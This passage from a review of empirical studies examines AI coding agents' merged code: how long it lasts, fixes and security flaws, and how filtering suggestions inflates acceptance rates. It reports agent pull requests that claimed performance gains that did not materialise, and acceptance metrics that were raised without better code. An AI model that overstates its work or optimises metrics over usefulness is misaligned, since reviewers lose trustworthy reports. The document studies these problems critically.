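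**Vendored and generated files** can easily lead a study to measure the wrong thing, because projects tend to replace this third-party and machine-generated code wholesale. Of the 854,139 lines in the original data, 205,180 were in such files. People's pull requests contained 96% of those 205,180 lines, most of them in one bundled file.

With these files included and all repositories combined, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with 20.4% of the supervised agents' lines and 21.7% of Devin's. The hazard ratios were 0.38 and 0.39, which would make agents' code look much longer-lasting. Without the files, the share of human lines that changed fell to 25.0%, and both ratios rose to about 0.9. The files made much less difference in comparisons within repositories.

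**Clustering by repository** accounts for lines in the same repository often changing together. For example, a developer who reformats a whole directory changes thousands of lines with one decision. A simple model treats each of those lines as separate evidence, which can make a result look more certain than it is. With clustering, precision depends much more on the number of repositories than on the number of lines.

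Across all repositories, the hazard ratio for changes to Devin's code compared with people's was 0.90. Clustering by repository gave an interval from 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's lines could be changing at less than half the rate of people's or at nearly twice the rate. Treating lines as independent gave the same ratio but an interval from 0.88 to 0.91, which makes the evidence that Devin's code lasts longer look conclusive.

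Most of the other results for Devin depended on the same choice. In the 22 analyses that combined all repositories, Devin's code changed sooner than people's code in 15 when lines were treated as independent, in nine when they were clustered by pull request, and in three when they were clustered by repository, which is no more than shuffled labels produced. No analysis within repositories found a difference, but only 31 repositories had code from both Devin and people. That was enough to reliably detect only differences of about threefold, so smaller ones could easily exist.

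This also affects their first study, which clustered by pull request, so its intervals were probably too narrow. Even so, the advantage for supervised agents in that study's main comparison, which counted each pull request once, remained significant in the reanalysis.

Devin's hazard ratio across all repositories depended heavily on one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Only 4.8% of those lines were later changed. Leaving out that pull request raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither figure was statistically significant.

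Tracking lines by their number in the file caused a different kind of error. If a developer inserts a line at the top, every line below it gets a new number, and a simple tracker can count those lines as changed. Rahman and colleagues compared this method with one that follows lines through moves and file renames, using the same set of about 276,000 lines for both. Tracking by number found roughly twice as many changes. After checking about 300 lines by hand, they estimated that only 36% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 99% for the other method. Most of the changes in a churn figure based on line numbers could therefore be false.

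Some edits that alter a line's text are trivial, and 18.8% of them changed only the spacing. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin to satisfy an automatic style check, and only 17 of those edits changed the code's structure. When the researchers counted only structural changes, the within-repository ratio for supervised agents fell from 0.81 to 0.72 and became statistically significant.

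Early changes can also be part of the original job. Devin's later commits to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and 14 of a sample of 20 continued the original work, either as the same task or as the next in a series. Copilot's later commits to its own code came after a median of 42 days and were usually for something new. A two-week churn figure for Devin will therefore include some work that a different tool or a more patient developer would have finished before merging. People still made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code.

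### Five published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues then applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own data as closely as they could. They measured the share of lines still unchanged after three weeks, using the design from Popescu and colleagues but counting individual lines instead of whole commits.

| Written by | Lines unchanged after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 96.1% |
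| Codex | 93.2% |
| People | 91.7% |
| Devin | 88.6% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 77.2% |

Code from Claude Code and Devin didn't last as long as code written by people, as in the original study, but code from Copilot and Codex lasted longer. In comparisons within the same repository, only Copilot's code still differed from people's, and it lasted longer. This suggests that at least part of the original result came from which repositories the agents were working in.

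When Kraishan's design was repeated, Copilot's code again had less churn than code written by people. Claude Code, which had the lowest churn in the original study, now had slightly more than people. After adjustment for the repository, no agent's churn differed significantly.

The other three designs gave mixed results. Xia and Miller's finding of no overall difference held, but the direction of their result on repairs depended on how the researchers classified commits. Sawada and colleagues' finding that people do most of the later work on agents' files also held. The design of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues was not comparable because they had counted follow-up fixes, while the new data covered changes of any kind.

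According to the reanalysis, a single choice changes the result of each of the five designs. That claim is too strong for the last two, since one finding survived and the other was not properly tested. But there is good evidence that in the comparisons of individual agents, the choice of repositories influenced the results as much as the choice of agent.

### Predicting changes at the time of the merge

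If reviewers could predict from the code how long it would last, they could in principle use that prediction when deciding whether to accept it. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files changed by agents would change again by the end of 2025. They trained several models on the words and symbols in each file, then tested them on repositories excluded from the training data.

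Each model's score is how often it would rank a file that later changed above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best models scored about 0.70. Files that change often tend to keep changing, whoever writes the next change, so a much simpler model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months scored 0.78.

Predicting which lines would change was harder still. Among the 10% of lines in each file that the model rated most likely to change, 36.7% did, compared with 30.1% of lines picked at random. Picking the longest lines did better, at 39.7%. Predicting whether a file would change within a day, a week, a month or later scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

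These models used word counts, which may miss much of what a developer who knows the project would notice. Still, how long code lasts evidently depends largely on the file it goes into, and someone deciding whether to accept a suggestion looks mostly at the suggestion.

### Merge rates beside survival

None of these studies was designed to test whether higher acceptance rates go with longer-lasting code, but two used the same source of pull requests, so their figures allow a rough comparison. The merge rates below are the number of merged pull requests in Kraishan's data divided by the number submitted. The other columns come from Rahman and colleagues, with each pull request counted once. Cursor and Claude Code are missing because they had too few pull requests for a useful estimate.

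| Written by | Pull requests merged | Lines changed by the end of 2025 | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 24.4% | 0.69 |
| People | 76% | 34.5% | 1 |
| Devin | 54% | 38.0% | 0.96 |
| Copilot | 43% | 22.5% | 0.75 |

Projects merged Codex's pull requests almost twice as often as Copilot's, yet the code from both lasted about equally long. Projects also merged Devin's pull requests more often than Copilot's, but Devin's code was changed sooner. Across these three agents, at least, the merge rate was a poor predictor of how long the code would last.

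The way the products worked in 2025 probably explains part of this. Popescu and colleagues point out that Codex opened a pull request only after a person had approved the work, while Copilot could open a draft by itself. Codex's weaker attempts may therefore never have become pull requests, while Copilot's did and were counted as rejections. Copilot's low merge rate could also have raised its survival figures, if reviewers rejected the code that would soon have needed rewriting.

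All the projects were public, and companies with their own review rules may get different results. The code that Rahman, Popescu and Kraishan studied dates from August 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones that wrote it. A study that follows code for five months can only cover agents that are at least five months old. Collecting newer code from the same projects won't work for every agent, because Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories in the first half of 2026.

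## Bug fixes, reverts and security flaws after AI code is merged

In 2026 several groups looked for faults in coding agents' merged code, because how long code lasts does not show whether it was faulty. Some classified later changes by purpose, some checked follow-up fixes individually, and others scanned the code for unfixed flaws.

### A year of corrections in 182 projects

Xia and Miller tracked the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose active projects with at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people. They identified agents' commits by the author's name, email address or signature. When a later commit changed or deleted a line, they recorded that commit's purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

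The table compares agents' lines with people's lines in the same project.

| Reason for the later change | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Any correction | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.20 (0.82 to 1.75) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57 to 3.54) |

Lines written by agents changed at about the same overall rate as lines written by people, but their rate of corrective maintenance was 49% higher, mainly because of bug fixes. The absolute gap was small, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days of the merge. The estimated revert rate was also higher for agents' lines, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. The true rate could be anywhere from just over half to three and a half times the rate for people's lines.

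The result on corrections depends on how well the researchers classified the commits. Xia and Miller mostly used rules based on the files changed, keywords, and message prefixes such as "fix:", and passed unclear cases to a language model. Their classifications closely matched one researcher's own labels for 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the hazard ratio for corrections was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was statistically significant. Developers write "fix:" in front of many kinds of change. For example, the commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines had that prefix, so the keyword rules counted it as a bug fix.

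Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules agreed with human labels much less often than Xia and Miller's classifier did, so the reanalysis does not refute the 49% figure. But the interval for that figure starts at 1.05, so a modest number of wrong labels could make the result non-significant.

Xia and Miller also compared projects month by month. When agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. For a project where 20% of commits were corrections, that would raise the share to about 21%. The statistical model allowed for each project's usual level and its number of commits, but not for other changes over the same months. Agents' share of the code and the need for corrections may both have grown as the projects did.

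### Follow-up fixes checked one by one

A bug fix that changes a line written by an agent does not prove that the agent caused the bug. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) therefore checked whether each fix repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. They used merged pull requests from AIDev, in repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars. For each, they looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days.

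Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had at least one later change that was a possible fix. A language model then read the descriptions and code changes of each pull request and its possible fix, and judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. A researcher checked 60 fixes that the model had confirmed and agreed with 54.

Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a verified fix. For about four in five pull requests with a candidate fix, the later fix to the same file was apparently for something else. Counting every fix to a file as evidence against the last change would therefore have overestimated the problem about fivefold.

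The researchers compared agents with people using only pull requests from the same period. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 3.68% (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

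This comparison is almost entirely between Codex and Devin in the first half of 2025. The shared period ended in June 2025 and included only four pull requests from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot's pull requests. The researchers also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the task, and a larger change has more places where a fault can occur.

Two studies using different methods found that merged code from AI agents needed repair about 1.5 times as often as merged code from people. The lower limits of both estimates are close to 1, so the true difference could be much smaller.

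### Who maintains the code

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, got the opposite result for bug fixes. They compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories and followed them until the end of January 2026.

| Later commits to the files | Created by agents | Created by people |
|---|---|---|
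| Total | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Made by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |
| Adding features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Fixing bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |

The agents' files received 181 bug fixes, 36% fewer than the 284 in the same number of files written by people. Developers more often extended the agents' files with new features. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the original code may not have covered everything the project needed. That is possible, but developers also extend code because it works and people use it.

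Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid an agent's file because they find it hard to understand, so fewer changes don't necessarily mean better code. The two groups also probably contained different kinds of files, since 16.2% of the commits to people's files changed only documentation, compared with 10.8% for agents' files.

Differences in the code studied may explain much of the disagreement about bug fixes. Sawada and colleagues studied only new files, but a pull request often edits existing code, where an agent can break something that used to work. They also left out Codex, which produced nearly half of the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed.

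The studies' findings also seem to differ on who makes the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among verified fixes to agents' pull requests, the original agent opened 69.6%, people 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. In Xia and Miller's data, people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. In Sawada and colleagues' data, people made most of the later commits, but these included all kinds of maintenance. Agents may make many of the repairs to their own recent work, while people do most of the extending and reorganizing.

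Part of the difference comes from how researchers identify an agent's work. Codex usually commits under the developer's own account, so researchers who check the commit's author will usually credit a Codex fix to the developer, while those who check who opened the pull request can credit it to Codex. Xia and Miller used commits, so their human group probably includes some of Codex's code, which would make the two groups look more alike.

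Even when an agent fixes a fault, a person may have had to notice it, describe it to the agent and check the repair. None of these studies measured that work.

### Security weaknesses and other flaws that remain

Counting fixes misses faults that nobody has noticed. To look for these, Xia and Miller scanned the files each commit changed, as they were before and after it, with tools that flag risky code without running it. Per changed line, agents introduced 14% more security warnings than people did, and 51% more of the serious ones. They also introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities through third-party packages, and 15% more of the serious ones.

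The statistical evidence for higher warning rates is much stronger than the evidence on bug fixes. But a warning is weaker evidence of harm than a bug fix, because the tools flag patterns that can be dangerous, and some are harmless where they appear. Lines written by agents did not have a significantly higher rate of security fixes. Many of the extra warnings may have been false alarms, or the projects may not have dealt with them yet.

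Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, checked how many of the flaws that AI tools introduce remain in the code. They studied 302,600 commits with an identifiable trace of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They scanned the code before and after each commit, then scanned the latest version of the repository.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily cause failures. Typical examples were unused variables and code that catches every error without reporting it. Another 6.0% were likely errors and 4.7% were security issues.

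Of the issues the researchers could trace, 22.7% remained in the latest version. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If projects removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the older issues than the newer ones would remain. Most removals may therefore happen early, although the older issues also came from different commits and earlier tools. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason.

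Liu and colleagues did not include human-written code for comparison, so their figures can't show whether flaws in human-written code disappear faster. In a manual check of 99 issues flagged by the scans, about 86% were real, and the researchers' method for determining whether an issue remained was correct about 85% of the time.

The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

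Some of the faults were serious. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands on the database. That code stayed in the project for several weeks.

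### Why reverts are hard to interpret

Reverts seem to be the clearest sign that maintainers regret accepting a change, but they are rare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted about 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, 32% below the rate for people. The rate for OpenHands, an open-source agent, was 34% above the rate for people. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 commits would contain about ten reverts on average, but could easily contain six or fourteen by chance.

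Revert rates also depend heavily on how a revert is defined. The figures for Claude Code imply that projects reverted about 1.6% of people's commits. Kraishan counted whole pull requests and used a looser test, and found a rate of 11.5% for people, about seven times as high. That gap is much larger than the gap between most agents and people. In Kraishan's data, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from people.

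Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, did not use reverts as a main outcome because they can result from redesign or reorganization as well as faults. A low revert rate does not prove that code is good either, because developers often fix a fault with a new commit instead of a revert, especially when other code already depends on the change.

### Did the approval foresee trouble?

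People had approved nearly all of the merged code in these studies, including code with faults. Rejected changes have no later history for comparison, so researchers have looked for signs at merge time that could have predicted which changes would need fixing.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined four possible signs that an agent pull request would later need a verified fix: time under review, number of commits, amount of rewriting after the pull request opened, and number of review comments and other review items. Across all the repositories, the pull requests that later needed a fix were nearly identical on these measures to those that did not. The ones that needed a fix had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review items.

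Within the same repository, however, pull requests with more review items were more likely to need a fix later. The overall pattern may therefore come from differences between projects, such as how much their reviewers usually write. Within a project, a long discussion may be a sign that the change was difficult.

The number of commits was the strongest sign that a pull request would need a fix. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing one, if both changed the same number of files. Few pull requests differ by that much. By the same formula, going from three commits to seven multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If 4% of pull requests with three commits needed a fix, about 7% of those with seven would, so a reviewer who treated every seven-commit pull request as faulty would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

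Reviewers do not seem to give much weight to the number of commits in a pull request. In Nachuma and Zibran's analysis of 33,596 agent pull requests, the number of commits had no significant relationship with merging after they accounted for other features of the review. The strongest predictor of merging was whether the pull request had received a review. This may be because reviewers spent their time on changes they already thought were worth merging.

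Review may catch problems. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines of code were changed more often, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the unreviewed share, this relative rate was about 6% higher. The rate counts every kind of later change, including new features, so it doesn't measure faults alone.

This result is also weak evidence that review helps. The unreviewed share included pull requests from people as well as agents, and the researchers did not test whether the agent changes that skipped review caused the extra work. The interval for the effect barely excluded zero, and the researchers had chosen this characteristic and five others after exploring a longer list. Together, the six explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

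Approval will predict later faults poorly if it depends on more than the quality of the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent pull requests that were meant to make software faster or reduce its use of memory and other resources. Maintainers had merged 57% of the 1,105 that were closed. The best predictor of whether a pull request was merged was how the repository's maintainers had treated agents' earlier pull requests.

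| Agents' earlier pull requests merged by the repository | New performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| 40% to 91% | 57% |
| More than 91% | 84% |

The type of inefficiency and the presence of tests made no significant difference to whether a fix was merged. Fixes that included a measurement of the improvement were slightly less likely to be merged, but this was not significant after adjusting for the agent. The main difference was in the share of changed lines that were deletions, which was typically 26% in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. This difference also appeared within the same agent and the same repository. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that replace existing code to fixes that add more.

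Agents may do better work in some projects, so a repository's history doesn't necessarily reflect prejudice. The researchers' categories also missed some of what a reader can see in the code. They had a language model choose which fix to merge in each of 40 pairs, without showing it the outcomes. Each pair contained one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs.

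Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes to see whether they worked. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made it worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the project's tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected fixes, six delivered the claimed improvement, four delivered part of it and 13 did not deliver it.

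The merged fixes did better than the rejected ones, which suggests that maintainers' decisions partly reflected the quality of the fixes. But the researchers selected the two groups differently and judged them by different rules, so they did not compare the success rates statistically. The merged group contained only fixes that changed a test and were practical to run, while the rejected group contained fixes whose descriptions included a measurement.

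AI-written fixes can be merged with little visible review. In one case, Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, to store frequency data instead of recalculating it. The project's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening it, without a comment. The new code never set one of the values it needed to recognize stored data, so it still recalculated the frequencies for decoded audio each time.

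Rejections can be just as uninformative. Maintainers gave no reason in 61% of them, and Devin closed 37 of the 480 rejected pull requests after a week without activity. No person had written anything in 26 of those 37. A training dataset that treated every closed pull request as a rejection would include some that nobody had decided to reject.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) also reports severe problems in some of the 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by agents that it examined, and concludes that merging does not reliably reflect code quality. The study shows that faulty code can pass approval, but it can't show whether rejected code would have been worse because it covered only merged code.

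### From merging to pressing Tab

Merging code is usually a stricter form of approval than accepting a suggestion in the editor, because by then the developer has had a chance to run and edit the code, automated tests may have checked it, and a colleague may have read it.

None of these studies tested inline suggestions, so they don't show whether acceptance in the editor predicts later faults even less well than merging does. It might not, because a developer who accepts one line can compare it with what they were about to write, which may be easier than judging several hundred lines from an agent.

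Many bad suggestions that developers accept also never reach the merge. In the 2022 survey of Copilot users, developers had deleted or substantially rewritten about 24 of every 100 accepted suggestions within ten minutes. If they then merged the other 76 and later had to fix four, the fault rate in the project's history would be about 5%. With the early deletions and rewrites included, 28 of the 100 accepted suggestions would have needed substantial changes.

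A merge also combines many smaller decisions. The average developer in that survey accepted 504 suggestions in four weeks, and dozens of them could end up in one pull request alongside code the developer typed. If the pull request later needs a fix, you can't tell from its merge record which accepted suggestion, if any, was at fault.

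## How choosing which suggestions to show raises the acceptance rate

A vendor can raise its acceptance rate without improving its model's code by showing developers fewer or shorter suggestions. Matt gives an extreme example in *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, a blog post from the makers of the coding assistant Codeium. Codeium could get close to 100% acceptance by suggesting only the semicolons that end lines of Java.

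### Copilot's early filter

GitHub (2023) announced that it had added a small model to Copilot's editor extension to hold back suggestions likely to disrupt the developer's work. The company reported 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions and a higher acceptance rate. It did not report how many useful suggestions the filter also withheld.

For *Copilot Internals*, Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension and found a filter of this kind. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing one lowered it. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not request a suggestion from the main model. The filter ran before the model had written any code, so the score could not be based on the suggestion itself. In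 *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) credits a more elaborate filter with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate, which would take a rate of 30% to about 32%. Copilot got a new model in the same update, so the model may have caused part of the rise.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

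Mozannar and colleagues worked out when showing a suggestion saves time. Suppose a developer needs W seconds to write a piece of code unaided, V seconds to check a suggestion, and E seconds to edit it after accepting it. L is the time spent waiting for the suggestion, and p is the chance that the developer accepts it. A developer who rejects it still has to write the code, so on average

time with the suggestion = V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

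Subtracting this from W gives

time saved = p × (W − E) − (V + L)

The suggestion saves time only if p is above a threshold:

p* = (V + L) ÷ (W − E)

If a piece of code takes 30 seconds to write by hand, and a suggestion takes one second to wait for, four to check and 10 to edit once accepted, then accepting the suggestion saves 20 seconds of work, but waiting and checking take five seconds either way. Showing it therefore saves time on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. At a 40% chance it saves an average of three seconds, and at 10% it loses three.

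The formula assumes that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion is no help. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that rejected suggestions can be useful.

The threshold also differs between suggestions. A function that takes five minutes to write by hand, 30 seconds to check and one minute to edit is worth showing if its chance of being accepted is above 12.5%, ignoring the wait. A word that takes three seconds to type and one second to check needs a chance above 33%. Hiding every suggestion below 20% would therefore hide some functions worth showing and leave in some words that aren't.

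Setting the right threshold each time would have required the researchers to predict how long each step takes. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so their filter used only the predicted chance of acceptance. Telemetry also misses part of E, such as time spent repairing a fault weeks later.

### What happens when a filter hides half the suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues trained the filter on part of their Microsoft logs, which cover two weeks of Python programming by 535 Copilot users. The filter has two stages. The first uses only the existing code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and can block the request for a suggestion. The second also uses the suggestion itself. Its most useful inputs were Copilot's confidence in the suggestion and the suggestion's length.

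The researchers then applied the filter to logs they had not used for training, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had accepted 8.7% of the ones it would have hidden. The table shows the effect on 1,000 suggestions.

| | Without the filter | Hidden by the filter | Still shown |
|---|---|---|---|
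| Suggestions | 1,000 | 529 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 46 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 8.7% | 38.0% |

The acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 38%, although the model's code is exactly the same and programmers accept about a fifth fewer suggestions.

The paper gives the new rate as 45.6%, which the researchers expected to be an overestimate. Their calculation subtracts 4.6% of the 225 accepted suggestions, or about 10. But the filter hides 46 accepted suggestions, which is 4.6% of all the suggestions shown. The same error seems to affect their result for a milder setting, which hid 25.3% of suggestions. They report a rise of 7.2 percentage points, but their figures imply about 5.8.

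The acceptance rate is 38% however long programmers would spend on the suggestions that the filter hides, but whether they benefit depends on that time. If they would spend three seconds on each, hiding 529 saves about 26 minutes. The filter then saves them time overall unless the 46 they would have accepted save more than about 34 seconds of writing each. But programmers may dismiss most of these suggestions in 0.3 seconds without reading them. In that case, hiding them saves less than three minutes, and the filter does more harm than good if each lost acceptance would have saved more than about three seconds of writing.

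### Filters tested on working developers

Mozannar and colleagues did not test their filter on people, but JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has tested similar filters on its users. It ran A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a product. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) reports that a filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, without changing the model that wrote the code. According to the company, the share of code that came from completions held steady.

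The results in a later paper by JetBrains staff are less reassuring about that share. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for the company's cloud-based completions in three languages.

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Cancellations per suggestion shown | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% |
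| Share of code from completions | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |

The increases in acceptance rate were statistically significant, but the decreases in the share of code from completions were not. However, each test had fewer than 300 users, and all three showed a decrease. The researchers also tested a second filter, which runs before the model generates anything, on 3,511 Kotlin users. It raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the share of code from completions by 2.4%, both significant changes.

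The second filter was set to block about 20% of requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Users behaved differently when they saw fewer suggestions, which triggered more requests. Calculations from old logs, including the one for Mozannar and colleagues' filter, can't account for this change in behavior.

JetBrains' filters select partly for quality. They withhold code that would not compile, and the company trains one of them to give an accepted suggestion less credit the more the user edits it afterwards. Some of the rise in acceptance may therefore come from showing better code, but the acceptance rate can't show how much.

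In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) describe a filter that uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances to decide which suggestion requests to block. It does not use the text of the code or the suggestion. After they introduced it at their research centre, the filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% (427 of 2,319 suggestions) to 34.2% (486 of 1,422).

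The filter can't explain all of that rise. Even if developers would have rejected every suggestion it blocked, the rate would have reached only 28.4% (18.4% ÷ 0.649). Developers accepted more suggestions per request than before (22.2%, up from 18.4%). They may have become more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or may have been doing different work. Only nine people used the tool regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning the filter at random.

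Filtering can also lower the acceptance rate. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) compared several filters with no filter in a two-week trial with 34 developers. One filter, modelled on Copilot's, blocked 29% of requests, yet developers accepted only 0.62% of the suggestions it let through, compared with 1.42% without any filter. The suggestions they did accept were more similar to the code in the file 30 seconds later (a score of 0.94 against 0.76). Developers accepted at most about 60 suggestions with that filter, but the result still illustrates that acceptance and even very short-term retention can move in opposite directions.

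Filtering also makes it harder to collect training data for the next filter, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they don't see. JetBrains has to switch its filters off to get unbiased training data, and its researchers say this noticeably worsens the product for the users affected.

### Why predicted acceptance favours short suggestions

An assistant can also use predicted acceptance to choose between several possible suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short ones, which have less room for mistakes.

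The researchers tested the idea on 164 small Python problems with known solutions. They trained a model on the Copilot logs to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion. For each problem, they gave the model the description and up to three lines of the solution, then used it to score every opening fragment of the solution, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete code. Since every candidate contained only correct code, the complete solution was the most useful.

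When the model had only the description, the fragments it ranked highest were of almost every length, with no clear pattern. When it also had at least one line of code, its top-ranked fragment was in the shortest fifth for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if it had chosen at random. For at least 40 problems, the top-ranked fragment was a single token.

This is only modest evidence of a bias. The top choice was longer for most problems, and the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may have been mostly short. Nobody used the scores to train a code-writing model or showed the fragments to programmers. In a separate analysis, the suggestions that a similar model rated least likely to be accepted included single brackets and commas, so shorter suggestions are not always more likely to be accepted.

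GitHub later described the same problem in Copilot. *The road to better completions*, published in 2025, explains that the company had originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. Developers complained that the result did not meet their needs. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. The post doesn't include data on how much shorter the suggestions had become, but GitHub had little reason to invent a flaw in its own most popular feature.

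Short suggestions can still be a sensible choice. JetBrains (2024) limited one of its tools to single lines because longer suggestions save more typing but take more effort to review. A developer may prefer six one-line suggestions they can check at a glance to a six-line block they have to study. If the acceptance rate rises after such a change, each decision has become easier, but the resulting code may be no different.

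### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Vendors often announce a higher acceptance rate and fewer suggestions together. GitHub published A/B results for three 2025 releases of the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions, and Jackson and colleagues gave similar figures for Tab, Cursor's suggestion model. Neither company reported how the number of accepted suggestions changed, but multiplying the other two figures gives an estimate.

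| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

For May, for example, the calculation is 0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00. It treats all the published figures as relative changes and assumes the old and new versions had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion. JetBrains' results suggest that second assumption is only roughly true. The companies also gave no margins of error, so the −4% and +1% may not be real changes.

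April had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the only clear rise in the number of accepted suggestions. If the effects of the May and November releases compound, together they raised the acceptance rate by about 56%, while the number of accepted suggestions fell slightly.

GitHub could have produced exactly the May figures by keeping the old model and hiding 18.8% of its suggestions, if developers would have rejected all of the hidden ones. The acceptance rate would then have risen by 23.2% (1 ÷ 0.812 ≈ 1.232). GitHub reports that it also improved the suggestions. It may have, because the same totals could come from better suggestions in some places and missed chances to offer useful ones in others. Accepted suggestions may also have become longer or more useful. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to determine which of these changes occurred.

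Developers could still be better off. They accepted about as many suggestions in May as before but saw almost a fifth fewer, and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 20%. GitHub had made the model suggest less because developers complained that it suggested too much. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that a low acceptance rate means too many distractions, and that even a perfect model sometimes has too little information to predict what the developer will do next. They trained Tab itself to show no suggestion in such cases instead of adding a separate filter.

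Showing fewer suggestions is therefore a reasonable goal, but a vendor that pursues it should report the number of accepted suggestions as well as the acceptance rate. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes GitHub's latest tests, which come closer to this by tracking accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, partly to check that a faster model doesn't offer less useful code or interrupt people more.

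### Characters per opportunity

Codeium proposed a measure that a vendor couldn't improve by hiding suggestions. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines characters per opportunity as

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

An opportunity arises whenever the developer does something in the editor, such as typing a character. The attempt rate is the share of opportunities in which the tool tries to make a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the developer. Most of the terms cancel out, leaving

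characters per opportunity = characters accepted ÷ opportunities

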